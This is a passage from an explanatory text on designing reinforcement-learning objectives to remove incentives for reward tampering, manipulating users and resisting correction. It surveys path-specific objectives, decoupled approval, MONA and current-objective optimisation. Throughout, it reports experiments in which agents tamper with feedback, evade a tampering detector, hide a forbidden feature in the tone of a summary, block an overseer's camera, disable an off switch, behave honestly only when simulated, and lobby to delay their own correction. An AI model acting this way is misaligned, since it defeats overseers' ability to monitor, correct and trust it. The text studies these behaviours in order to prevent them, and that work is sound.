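The dotted arrow is the information link. The graph contains no numbers, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish it from a model, which adds each node's possible values and the probabilities that connect them. Many models fit the same graph, so anything that follows from the graph alone holds for all of them.

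### The path test

A recommender system chooses posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, but they also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks.

```
posts --> clicks
posts --> opinions --> clicks
```

Suppose an angry post makes the user angry, and an angry user clicks on it with probability 0.6. A calm user would click on the angry post with probability 0.4 and on a calm post with probability 0.5. The recommender therefore gets more clicks by showing the angry post. If that post left the user as calm as a calm post would have, the click rate would be only 0.4, so part of the angry post's value to the recommender comes from changing the user.

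Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this comparison into a definition. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes and $U$ is its utility. $U_{X_d}$ is its utility when $X$ takes the value it would have had under a different decision $d$, while everything else responds to the decision the agent actually made.

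They prove that a graph allows such an incentive only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node through $X$. In the recommender's graph, the path from posts through opinions to clicks meets this condition. The user's earlier opinions don't meet it because no arrow leads to them from the decision, even though they affect clicks and the recommender would gain from being able to set them.

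Everitt and colleagues then redesign the recommender by rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The user's opinions may still change, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked on before the recommendations began. Clicks that followed a long run of posts would reflect those posts' influence, so Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

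If the test finds no path, no model that fits the graph has the incentive. Finding a path shows only that at least one such model has it, and the designer's system may not. In the two-room example, the choice of room affects the light, which affects the prediction error. That path would remain if both lights came on half the time, but the best possible errors would be equal, so a penalty on error would give the agent no reason to prefer either room. Even where an incentive exists, the graph doesn't show how strong it is or whether training will find the behaviour that exploits it.

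The definition of a control incentive excludes side effects, so every optimal policy might change the user's opinions in the same harmful way even when the agent has no control incentive on them. The conclusion also depends on the designer drawing the right arrows in the causal diagram. Everitt and colleagues point out that many of these arrows follow from the designer's choices about the agent and its objective, though causal relationships that change over time are hard to draw.

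### Prediction error as a loss and as a reward

We can apply the test to the maze agent by treating its network as making two decisions at each step. The policy chooses an action, and the prediction head chooses a prediction of the next camera image.

```
action --> next position --> task reward
           next position --> next image --> prediction error
action ..> prediction --> prediction error
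```

Whether the error enters as a loss or as a reward changes which quantities count as utilities for each decision, but it doesn't change the arrows.

| Decision | What its update credits | Path through the next image |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Low prediction error | None |
| Action, error as a loss | Task reward | None that ends at the task reward |
| Action, error as a reward | Task reward and prediction error | Action, position, image, error |

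The prediction is trained to lower the error, but it can't change the image. When the error is a reward, it becomes a second utility for the action, which completes a path from the action through the image to the error.

A diagram of the world alone can therefore be misleading. The flour forecaster's announcement affects its error through the customers, but training that treats the outcomes as fixed gives the forecaster no credit for that influence. The diagram for such an update should leave out the arrow from the forecast to the customers.

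It isn't always obvious which quantities to draw as utilities. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) warns that auxiliary tasks, multiple losses and optimisers working on different timescales can all make it hard to tell what a system is optimising. In one example, two versions of a Q-learning algorithm receive feedback from the same function but converge to different behaviour, because only one corrects for how often it queries each action. A designer who drew a diagram from the feedback function alone would miss this difference.

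### Cutting some paths and keeping others

The redesigned recommender still responds to the user's preferences, but it has nothing to gain from changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the environment into a robust part, which the agent may use to reach its goals, and a *delicate* part, which it should not use as a means to an end.

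A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, since a designer may have no defensible way to rank them. Other states are delicate for practical or legal reasons. An agent that rewrites its reward function may also remove the penalty for rewriting it, and the law may forbid a trading system from deliberately moving a price. An agent may still have a reason to influence a delicate state that is left out of its reward, because the state can affect things that are rewarded, as opinions affect clicks.

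A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate state. If $Z$ is the delicate state and $\bar a$ is a default action, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

This is the return when the agent takes $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, but $Z$ develops as it would have after $\bar a$. Suppose the default action $\bar a$ in the recommender example is a calm post. The angry post is then worth 0.4, because the objective evaluates it using the opinions of a calm user. The calm post is worth 0.5, so the recommender now prefers it.

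The objective cuts the arrows that lead into the delicate state from the agent's action and from the robust state. It keeps the arrows that lead out of the delicate state, so the agent can still respond to opinions as they are. Unlike methods that penalise an agent for changing its environment, it gives the agent no reason to hold opinions constant.

To calculate the objective, the designer must estimate how the delicate state would develop without the agent's deliberate influence. Farquhar and colleagues call this the state's *natural* distribution and suggest three ways to estimate it.

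| Approach | What the designer assumes about the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | It develops as it would under a trusted default policy | A good simulator of the whole system exists |
| State baseline | It follows a chosen rule based on the previous state | The designer knows how it usually changes |
| Fixed state | It stays as it is | The designer expects little change |

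The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, because that would restore the path through the delicate state. If the designer instead uses the delicate state's actual response to the agent, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path to it, beside a river.

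| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges the person into the river and then takes the short path, for a return of 10. The designer forgot to include a penalty of 11 for barging, which would have reduced the return to −1.

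The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and uses the fixed-state estimate. While the person is on the path, it evaluates every plan as if they will stay there. In that evaluation, barging doesn't clear the short path, so the agent takes the long path and gets 1 by both measures. The designer could have prevented the barging with a penalty, but the example represents cases where nobody knows how to write one.

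If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that took a random action 10 per cent of the time and so sometimes barged by accident. After these accidents it took the short path, and its average return was 1.43 as measured and 0.9 after correction. An agent that kept to the long path even after an accident would have had a lower corrected return, because it would have incurred the penalty without getting the larger reward.

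The choice of default policy matters. Suppose the designer used a policy baseline whose default policy was to barge immediately. The agent would then plan as if the person were about to fall into the river whatever it did. It could keep trying the blocked path, each time expecting it to be clear on the next step.

### A recommender that changes its users

Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific objectives in a content-recommendation simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built for their work on hidden incentives. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, it picks users, with more loyal types more likely to appear, and a small neural network chooses an article for each. Users who click become more loyal, and all users become more interested in the type of article they were shown, whether or not they clicked.

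The networks learn by gradient descent to predict what users will click on. Every ten steps, an outer loop called population-based training replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. By default, the system gradually encourages predictable users to stay on the platform and to develop even more predictable tastes.

Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may earn loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change what people like. They then tried three new versions of the score that determined which networks were copied. The first used users' initial preferences, the second used the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, and the third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite kind of article grew slightly at every step.

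Averaged over 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced preference drift compared with the unmodified system, with similar accuracy. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, as intended. Training took less than 15 per cent longer.

Preferences still drifted considerably. Even a recommender that chose every article at random caused some drift, because users in the simulation always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender causes more, since it shows each user the same topics more often. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which keeps moving the networks between groups of users, slowed learning and drift at first, but it eventually made the networks more accurate, so preferences drifted further.

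Farquhar and colleagues call a state *stable* if unintentional influence is unlikely to harm it. Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes a system safe only if that state is also stable, and preferences in this simulation are not stable. They compare the difference between unintentional and deliberate influence to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making a user type out a phrase before deleting a file prevents accidents, but it doesn't stop an attacker. Path-specific objectives suit systems that are already protected against accidents but are open to deliberate manipulation.

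No test can show that a state is stable under every behaviour an agent might learn, although one harmful accident is enough to show that it is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are already influenced in many directions. They add that this stability could fail if the content that most interests a person also happens to radicalise them, because a recommender that only tries to interest them will then do harm.

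The simulation's designers could calculate how preferences would have changed under random recommendations because they had written the rules for the users. With real people, experiments generally can't measure the path-specific effect over more than one step. Loyalty, for example, affects both who comes back to click, which the objective counts, and whose preferences change, which the objective ignores. A real user can't provide the data to calculate this objective, because their loyalty would have to respond to two different recommendations in the same history: the actual one for the effect on clicks, and the default one for the effect on preferences.

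Outside a simulator, a designer has to make further assumptions, and the estimate may be wrong. A poor estimate can make the agent choose badly, but the agent still gets no credit for influencing the delicate state as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

An agent can also influence the feedback that trains it. Suppose an assistant can do useful work, which its supervisor rates at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates at 0. The button adds 10 to the next rating the training algorithm receives. Working earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so training reinforces pressing.

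Uesato and colleagues propose *decoupled approval*, which separates the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor rates. At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one of them, and the supervisor rates the other, called the query. The update changes only the probability of the query:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

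where $k$ is the query, $\tilde d$ is the rating as the algorithm receives it, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

If the assistant presses the button half the time, the button adds 5 to the average rating of any query. Queries about working then average 6 and queries about pressing average 5. The difference stays at 1 however much the button adds. Because the corruption $c$ is independent of the query, its contribution to the policy's expected update is $\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]$, which is zero for the same reason that a constant reward's contribution is zero.

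The supervisor's rating has to reflect an action's long-term usefulness, because the algorithm optimises each rating separately and ignores later ones. The proof also assumes that the agent's action shifts the ratings of all queries equally. If the button raised only the ratings of queries about pressing, and the assistant pressed it half the time, pressing would average 5 and working 1. Working would have the higher average only if the assistant pressed the button less than 10 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues think the equal-shift assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suggest that the method might still work where actions that raise their own ratings are rare enough.

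They tested it in REALab, a 3D simulation in which an agent receives its rating as the distance between two blocks and can change the rating by moving them. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10. A separate network, trained with access to the true rewards, stood in for the supervisor and did nothing to discourage tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering (per cent) | Average return |
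|---|---|---|
| Reward through the blocks | 78 | 1.0 |
| Reward through the blocks, with a tampering penalty | 84 | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6 | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26 | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12 | 11.9 |
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6 | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6 per cent is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate. Most of the improvement over the standard agent came with the switch to approval, but that comparison is uneven because the network that gave approval had learned from the true rewards. The comparison between approval and decoupled approval is fairer. There, the rate fell from 18 to 6 per cent with the policy gradient and from 26 to 12 per cent with the other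 algorithm. The results are averages over two training runs.

Without decoupling, the approval agents moved the blocks they came across on the way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for blocks. One-step optimisation had removed the incentive to create opportunities for tampering, but the agents still had an incentive to take any that arose.

Uesato and colleagues based the tampering penalty on a detector that had caught all the tampering by a separate agent. An agent trained with this penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. The penalty had given it a reason to evade the detector. Decoupling didn't need a detector because it removed the gain from tampering.

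Farquhar and colleagues interpret decoupled approval as a path-specific objective in which the feedback mechanism is the delicate state and the default action is a second, independent draw from the agent's policy. One disadvantage is that a human supervisor has to judge actions whose results nobody will see.

### Approval one step at a time

Decoupled approval breaks the connection between an action and the corruption of its own rating. *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rating attached to the action but stops the agent from getting credit for what happens later.

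An ordinary agent chooses its action at step $i$ to maximise the sum of all the rewards that follow. A MONA agent maximises only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. The overseer must predict an action's consequences without observing them.

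In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from each action through every later state and reward, whereas in MONA's diagram they run only through the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a trick that would increase its reward in a later step, though it may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

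Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments that they designed to encourage reward hacking over several steps. In the first two, they trained Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the reward for the second.

In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then code that passed them without solving the full problem. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The result held over ten runs of each method. Farquhar and colleagues had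 told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time, while nationality always predicted it. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. Changing only the nationality on the applications greatly reduced its score. The same change made no difference to the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

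In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still encoded nationality in its tone, which suggests that the monitor hadn't taught it to hide what it was doing. They think the model did this because it already tended to avoid the subject before training.

The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode was meant to end when the camera detected the first one going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. A MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they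 could find a planning horizon that was long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA's protection disappears if the overseer bases approval on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, letting the copy make the decision, and using the result as the approval for the summary. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it still controlled the copy's input. It learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and the decisions again depended on nationality. In the diagram, the path now runs from the summary through the copy's decision to the approval.

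A more capable overseer can cause the same problem without observing any outcome. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do best to predict an action's usefulness themselves, assuming the agent will continue the task but without seeing what it does next.

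### What one-step approval costs

Limiting an agent to plans that its overseer understands also prevents it from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players at first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a mistake would have given the move low approval, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it.

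How much performance MONA gives up depends on the quality of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would collect. If the approval equals the future reward that a human expert's policy would collect, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning can do better than that, but in the first two experiments some of its extra reward came from cheating. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time. They recommended more monitoring first, and saw MONA as preparation for systems whose behaviour people can't reliably check.

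MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step tricks, because an action that earns high approval for legitimate reasons may happen to make a later trick possible. A longer horizon doesn't always produce better results either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

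Tricks that fit into a single step remain possible. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. In the maze, the agent can press the television's button and get the large prediction error in the same step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. But if the overseer rewards prediction error directly, making the steps smaller doesn't remove the incentive to press the button.

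## Fixing which version of the objective is optimised

Many auxiliary rewards come from a scorer that changes during training. A curious agent is scored by a predictor that learns from the images the agent collects. A reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, may learn from judgements of the agent's own output. The agent can then raise its later rewards either by behaving in ways the scorer rates highly or by changing the scorer. *Current-objective optimisation* removes the gain from changing the scorer, because the agent judges every future outcome by the current scorer.

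### Scoring the future with today's objective

Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the parameters of the reward function at that time. At time $k$, a standard agent chooses its actions to maximise

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

where $m$ is the last time step. Its actions can affect both $S_t$ and $\Theta_t$, so rewriting the reward function is one way to raise the total. Schmidhuber met this problem in his 2003 work on Gödel machines, agents that can rewrite any of their own code. His solution was to have the agent evaluate simulated futures with the reward function it has now. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues express this as a change to one subscript:

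$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The value of $\Theta_k$ is settled before the agent acts at time $k$, so nothing the agent does can alter it.

To use this sum, an agent must predict the states a plan would lead to and run the current reward function on them, so a stream of reward numbers is not enough.

Suppose a curious agent has four steps left in its maze. The predictor's error in one corner, which is the agent's reward there, is 1 and halves each time the predictor trains on that view. Four new rooms would each give a reward of 0.8. Staying in the corner gives a total of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875$, while visiting the rooms gives 3.2. If the agent could stop the predictor from training, the corner would give 1 at every step, for a total of 4, so a standard agent has a reason to stop it. Under current-objective optimisation, the corner scores 4 whether or not the predictor trains,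 so the agent gains nothing by interfering with the training.

The agent also ignores the ordinary fading of novelty, which the designer wanted it to respond to. It goes to the corner expecting 4. After one step the corner is worth only 0.5, so the agent leaves for a fresh room. The mistake does little harm unless a door has locked behind the agent, in which case it gets 1.875 instead of a possible 3.2.

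### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the method with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds. One tile holds the current reward for a rock and another holds the reward for a diamond, and stepping on a tile switches its value between −1 and +1. The agent starts with the wrong objective, +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A user stands on the way to the goal area. If the agent passes the user, the values change to the intended ones, but the agent can also walk around the user.

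In a simplified grid with one rock and one diamond, the reward per step once everything is in place depends on which objective does the scoring:

| Plan | Objective in force at the time | Starting objective | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the diamond tile to +1, avoid the user, bring both | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid the user, bring the rock | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Pass the user, then bring the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
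| Pass the user, then bring the rock | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A standard agent maximises the objective in force at the time. It makes sure that both tiles show +1 and collects everything.

At first, a current-objective agent scores plans by the starting objective, so it has no reason to use the tiles. How it treats the user depends on how it expects to behave after a correction. If it passes the user, it will pursue diamonds from then on, whatever it had planned. Everitt and colleagues call such a change of plan *time-inconsistent*. In a longer episode, an agent might spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then remove them to make room for diamonds.

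A *TI-considering* agent, where TI stands for time-inconsistency, takes later changes to its goal into account. It knows that passing the user leads to the diamond, worth −1 under its present objective, and that avoiding the user leads to the rock, worth +1, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents would generally protect their goals because a future self with different goals would stop serving the present ones.

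A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will always pursue its current objective. It expects to bring the rock whether or not it passes the user, and both plans score +1. A detour gains it nothing, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. The idea comes from Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 work on agents that people can safely interrupt.

The TI-ignoring agent accepts correction but doesn't seek it. If the user stood in a distant corner of the grid, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks. It also has no reason to guard its objective against accidents, such as a fault that changes a tile. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the objective from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. If the objective is probably wrong at first, the TI-ignoring agent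 is the better choice.

### Constants in planning and in differentiation

A stop-gradient also holds a quantity constant, but only during differentiation, so it doesn't change the reward's value. If a designer put a stop-gradient around $\Theta_t$ in the grid, switching the diamond tile would still raise the best available reward from 1 to 2, and a policy gradient would still reinforce the switch. Replacing $\Theta_t$ with $\Theta_k$ does change the reward's value, so the same plan scores 0.

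Semi-gradient updates and current-objective agents both hold a quantity constant for one step and then refresh it. A current-objective agent maximises one sum of rewards at each step, and the sums from different steps can conflict. It therefore doesn't maximise any single sum over its whole life, just as semi-gradient updates don't follow the gradient of any single loss.

### What the guarantee assumes

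Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions to show that a TI-considering agent's only reason to influence its objective is to preserve it.

The objective must be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other systems can read the objective, the agent may rewrite it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate.

It must also be *uninformative* about how the world will change. If a user's response to a modified objective would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent has a reason to modify the objective and observe the response.

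Finally, the objective must be *state-based*, meaning that the reward for a future moment depends on the state of the world at that moment and not on the objective in force then. Suppose today's objective rewards the agent for scoring highly under next week's reward model. Holding today's objective fixed still leaves the agent with a reason to change that reward model, because today's objective depends on the score it gives.

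For a TI-ignoring agent, privacy and a state-based objective are enough to remove any reason to influence the objective. The agent plans as if its later selves won't observe any new objective, so it can't expect to learn from one. Everitt and colleagues accept that real systems often won't fully meet these conditions. A designer can still use the conditions to look for specific leaks, such as a reward model whose scores appear on a dashboard that the agent's supervisors act on.

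### Algorithms that ignore a later change

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and that some versions of Sarsa, a related algorithm, may be naturally TI-considering. Q-learning, which trains UNREAL's control heads, values each action as if the best next action will follow, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the next action the agent actually took.

The evidence comes from a related problem, in which the action an agent chooses may differ from the one that takes place, for example because a supervisor interrupts. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy in this setting. *Empirical* Sarsa learns from the next action that takes place, while *virtual* Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as though nobody would interfere. The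 evolution strategy searches for policies with a higher total reward without using knowledge of the environment's structure.

In one gridworld, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. In a third task, the agent chose whether to work in a simulation or in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality, while doing the task as intended earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy. If the policy exploited the flaw in that test, the supervisor forced the agent to abort, for a reward of −3.

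| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Policy under simulated oversight | Reward for that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation, exploits in both | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Chooses reality, exploits only there | 3 |

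The last column leaves out a 10 per cent chance that the environment reverses the agent's choice between simulation and reality. The evolution strategy got the most reward by learning to look honest when simulated. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see that the reward is flawed.

The off-switch result depends on whether the value estimate uses the action that took place or the one the agent would have taken if left alone. An earlier explanation was that Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of a policy other than the one it is following, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. An algorithm can't ignore interference in one case and allow for it in another unless the designer specifies which is which, so the algorithms that leave the off switch alone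 also drink the whisky.

Q-learning isn't a substitute for current-objective optimisation, however, because it trains on rewards as they arrive, and these include any gain from a changed reward function. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a deep version of Q-learning in a variant of rocks and diamonds where a switch raised the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Diamonds were still worth more under the true objective, but the agent learned to exploit the switch.

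### Paying the agent to accept a change

A designer can also get TI-ignoring behaviour by compensating the agent whenever its objective changes. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, gives an agent a terminal through which people can upload a new reward function. When they replace function $p$ with function $i$, the agent also receives a one-off *balancing term*

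$$V^*_p - V^*_i$$

where each $V^*$ is the most the agent could expect to earn from then on if that function stayed in place permanently. The payment exactly offsets what the agent gains or loses from the change. Holtman proves that an agent with this term always chooses the action it would choose if it expected its current reward function to last forever.

His example is a factory that can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars at each step. At first a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After the factory's sixth step, people decide to make petrol cars worth −2. The factory can delay this decision by building nine petrol cars and using the rest of its resources to lobby. A step of lobbying reduces the factory's reward by 2, and each step of delay adds 10, because petrol production earns 20 per step and electric only 10.

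If one step of lobbying delays the decision by one step, an agent without the balancing term gains 8 by lobbying, and it lobbies a lot. With stronger lobbying power, it puts the decision off indefinitely. With the balancing term and ten steps left, the agent would lose 100 from the change, ignoring discounting, and the term would add 100 back. In Holtman's simulations, that agent never lobbied at any level of lobbying power he tried.

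Indifference to the terminal leaves other problems. Holtman lists several from earlier work on stop buttons. The agent might take the terminal apart for useful components, build other agents that have no terminal, or dismantle equipment that only a future objective would need. In each case the agent damages people's ability to correct it as a by-product of something else, because an agent that doesn't care whether its objective is updated has no reason to keep updates possible.

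### Learning an objective the agent can't choose

An agent can plan for future updates instead of ignoring them, provided that it can't steer them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's actions only help to reveal it. It calls a process *unriggable* if the agent can't change the average reward function it expects to learn. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent may still be able to manipulate an unriggable one.

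In one example, a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the flip, the program can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded when the other colour wins, but it can't change which colour it plays. Whether or not it does this, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the program can't rig the average. It reverses the reward anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

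The main example is a child who learns which career to value by asking a parent. In the gridworld version, money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The correct career is the one the mother would name. Suppose the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". Its learning process gives equal weight to both careers until it asks, so it avoids asking and takes the money. The learning process scores this as 4.9, but the reward under the correct objective is −0.1. If the agent instead knows that the mother would say "banker", it walks over to ask her before taking the money and earns 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned 9.9.

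One remedy is *direct learning*, in which the agent treats the intended objective as an unknown fact and updates its beliefs as the user provides evidence. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those for current-objective optimisation, such an agent has no reason to influence the evidence except to make it more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it goes to a trustworthy user as soon as possible, even if it has to leave its route.

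But an agent with a reason to seek information may do so in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. The designer also has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the intended objective, because the agent never observes that objective and can't learn the relationship from data. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative or trust evidence it has corrupted.

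With the *counterfactual* method, the designer does not have to specify that relationship. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write the message itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward someone would have written had nobody switched it on, writing a message does not change its objective. More generally, the designer chooses a safe default policy, and the agent pursues the objective that the user would have given it under that policy. If the default is "go straight to the mother", the agent whose parents both favour medicine goes directly to the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

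This agent also has a reason to gather information, in this case about what would have happened under the default policy. To predict that, it needs a causal model that holds in both the actual and the hypothetical world, and the prediction can take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the default policy, including one prompted by the agent's own mistakes.

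Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle much of it in advance, when they know least about how it will fail. Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent plans ahead for what it will learn but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself. Users can then replace the process if it causes trouble, and the agent has no reason to resist.

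### A flawed objective stays flawed

Current-objective optimisation, which scores the whole future with today's objective, removes a reason to tamper with that objective, but the agent can still gain by exploiting its flaws. If the reward is prediction error, a noisy television scores just as highly under today's predictor as under tomorrow's, because neither can predict the noise. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect the same boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. If today's reward function overvalues boosts, an agent that scores the whole future with it will still favour that behaviour.

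The agent may also game an unchanged objective by changing its inputs. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of the grid in which the agent can add fake diamonds to its own observations, and the reward function counts them as real. One proposed remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation, since an agent that knows it added a fake diamond won't believe the diamond is real. But the reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. The predictive model that produces the beliefs also changes with training, so the designer must again choose whether the agent considers or ignores later changes to it.

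Opryshko and colleagues tested a fixed objective by training a reward model on early experience that contained no hacking, freezing it, and letting the agent continue learning from its scores. The agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks. One failure came in a gridworld where the shortest route crosses a forbidden cell. A supervisor was always present in the early data but only half the time later. The frozen model scored the new situation incorrectly, and in nine of ten runs the agent did worse than the worst run with the true reward. In one run on a simulated four-legged robot, the agent found errors in the reward model that drove its predicted return far above anything achievable, while its true performance collapsed.

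### What retraining does to the guarantee

Retraining can correct such errors. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a policy against a reward model, collect new human judgements, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. If they freeze the reward model within each round, the policy's outputs can't change how it scores them during that round. The outputs may shape the next reward model, but training doesn't reward the policy for this as long as each round's update uses only that round's scores.

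The protection weakens if actions in one round get credit for rewards in later rounds. This happens when an action's return includes rewards from a retrained reward model. It can also happen when developers keep the policies that score best after retraining, since a policy that pushed the reward model in its own favour would have an advantage. The outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments similarly restored missing credit.

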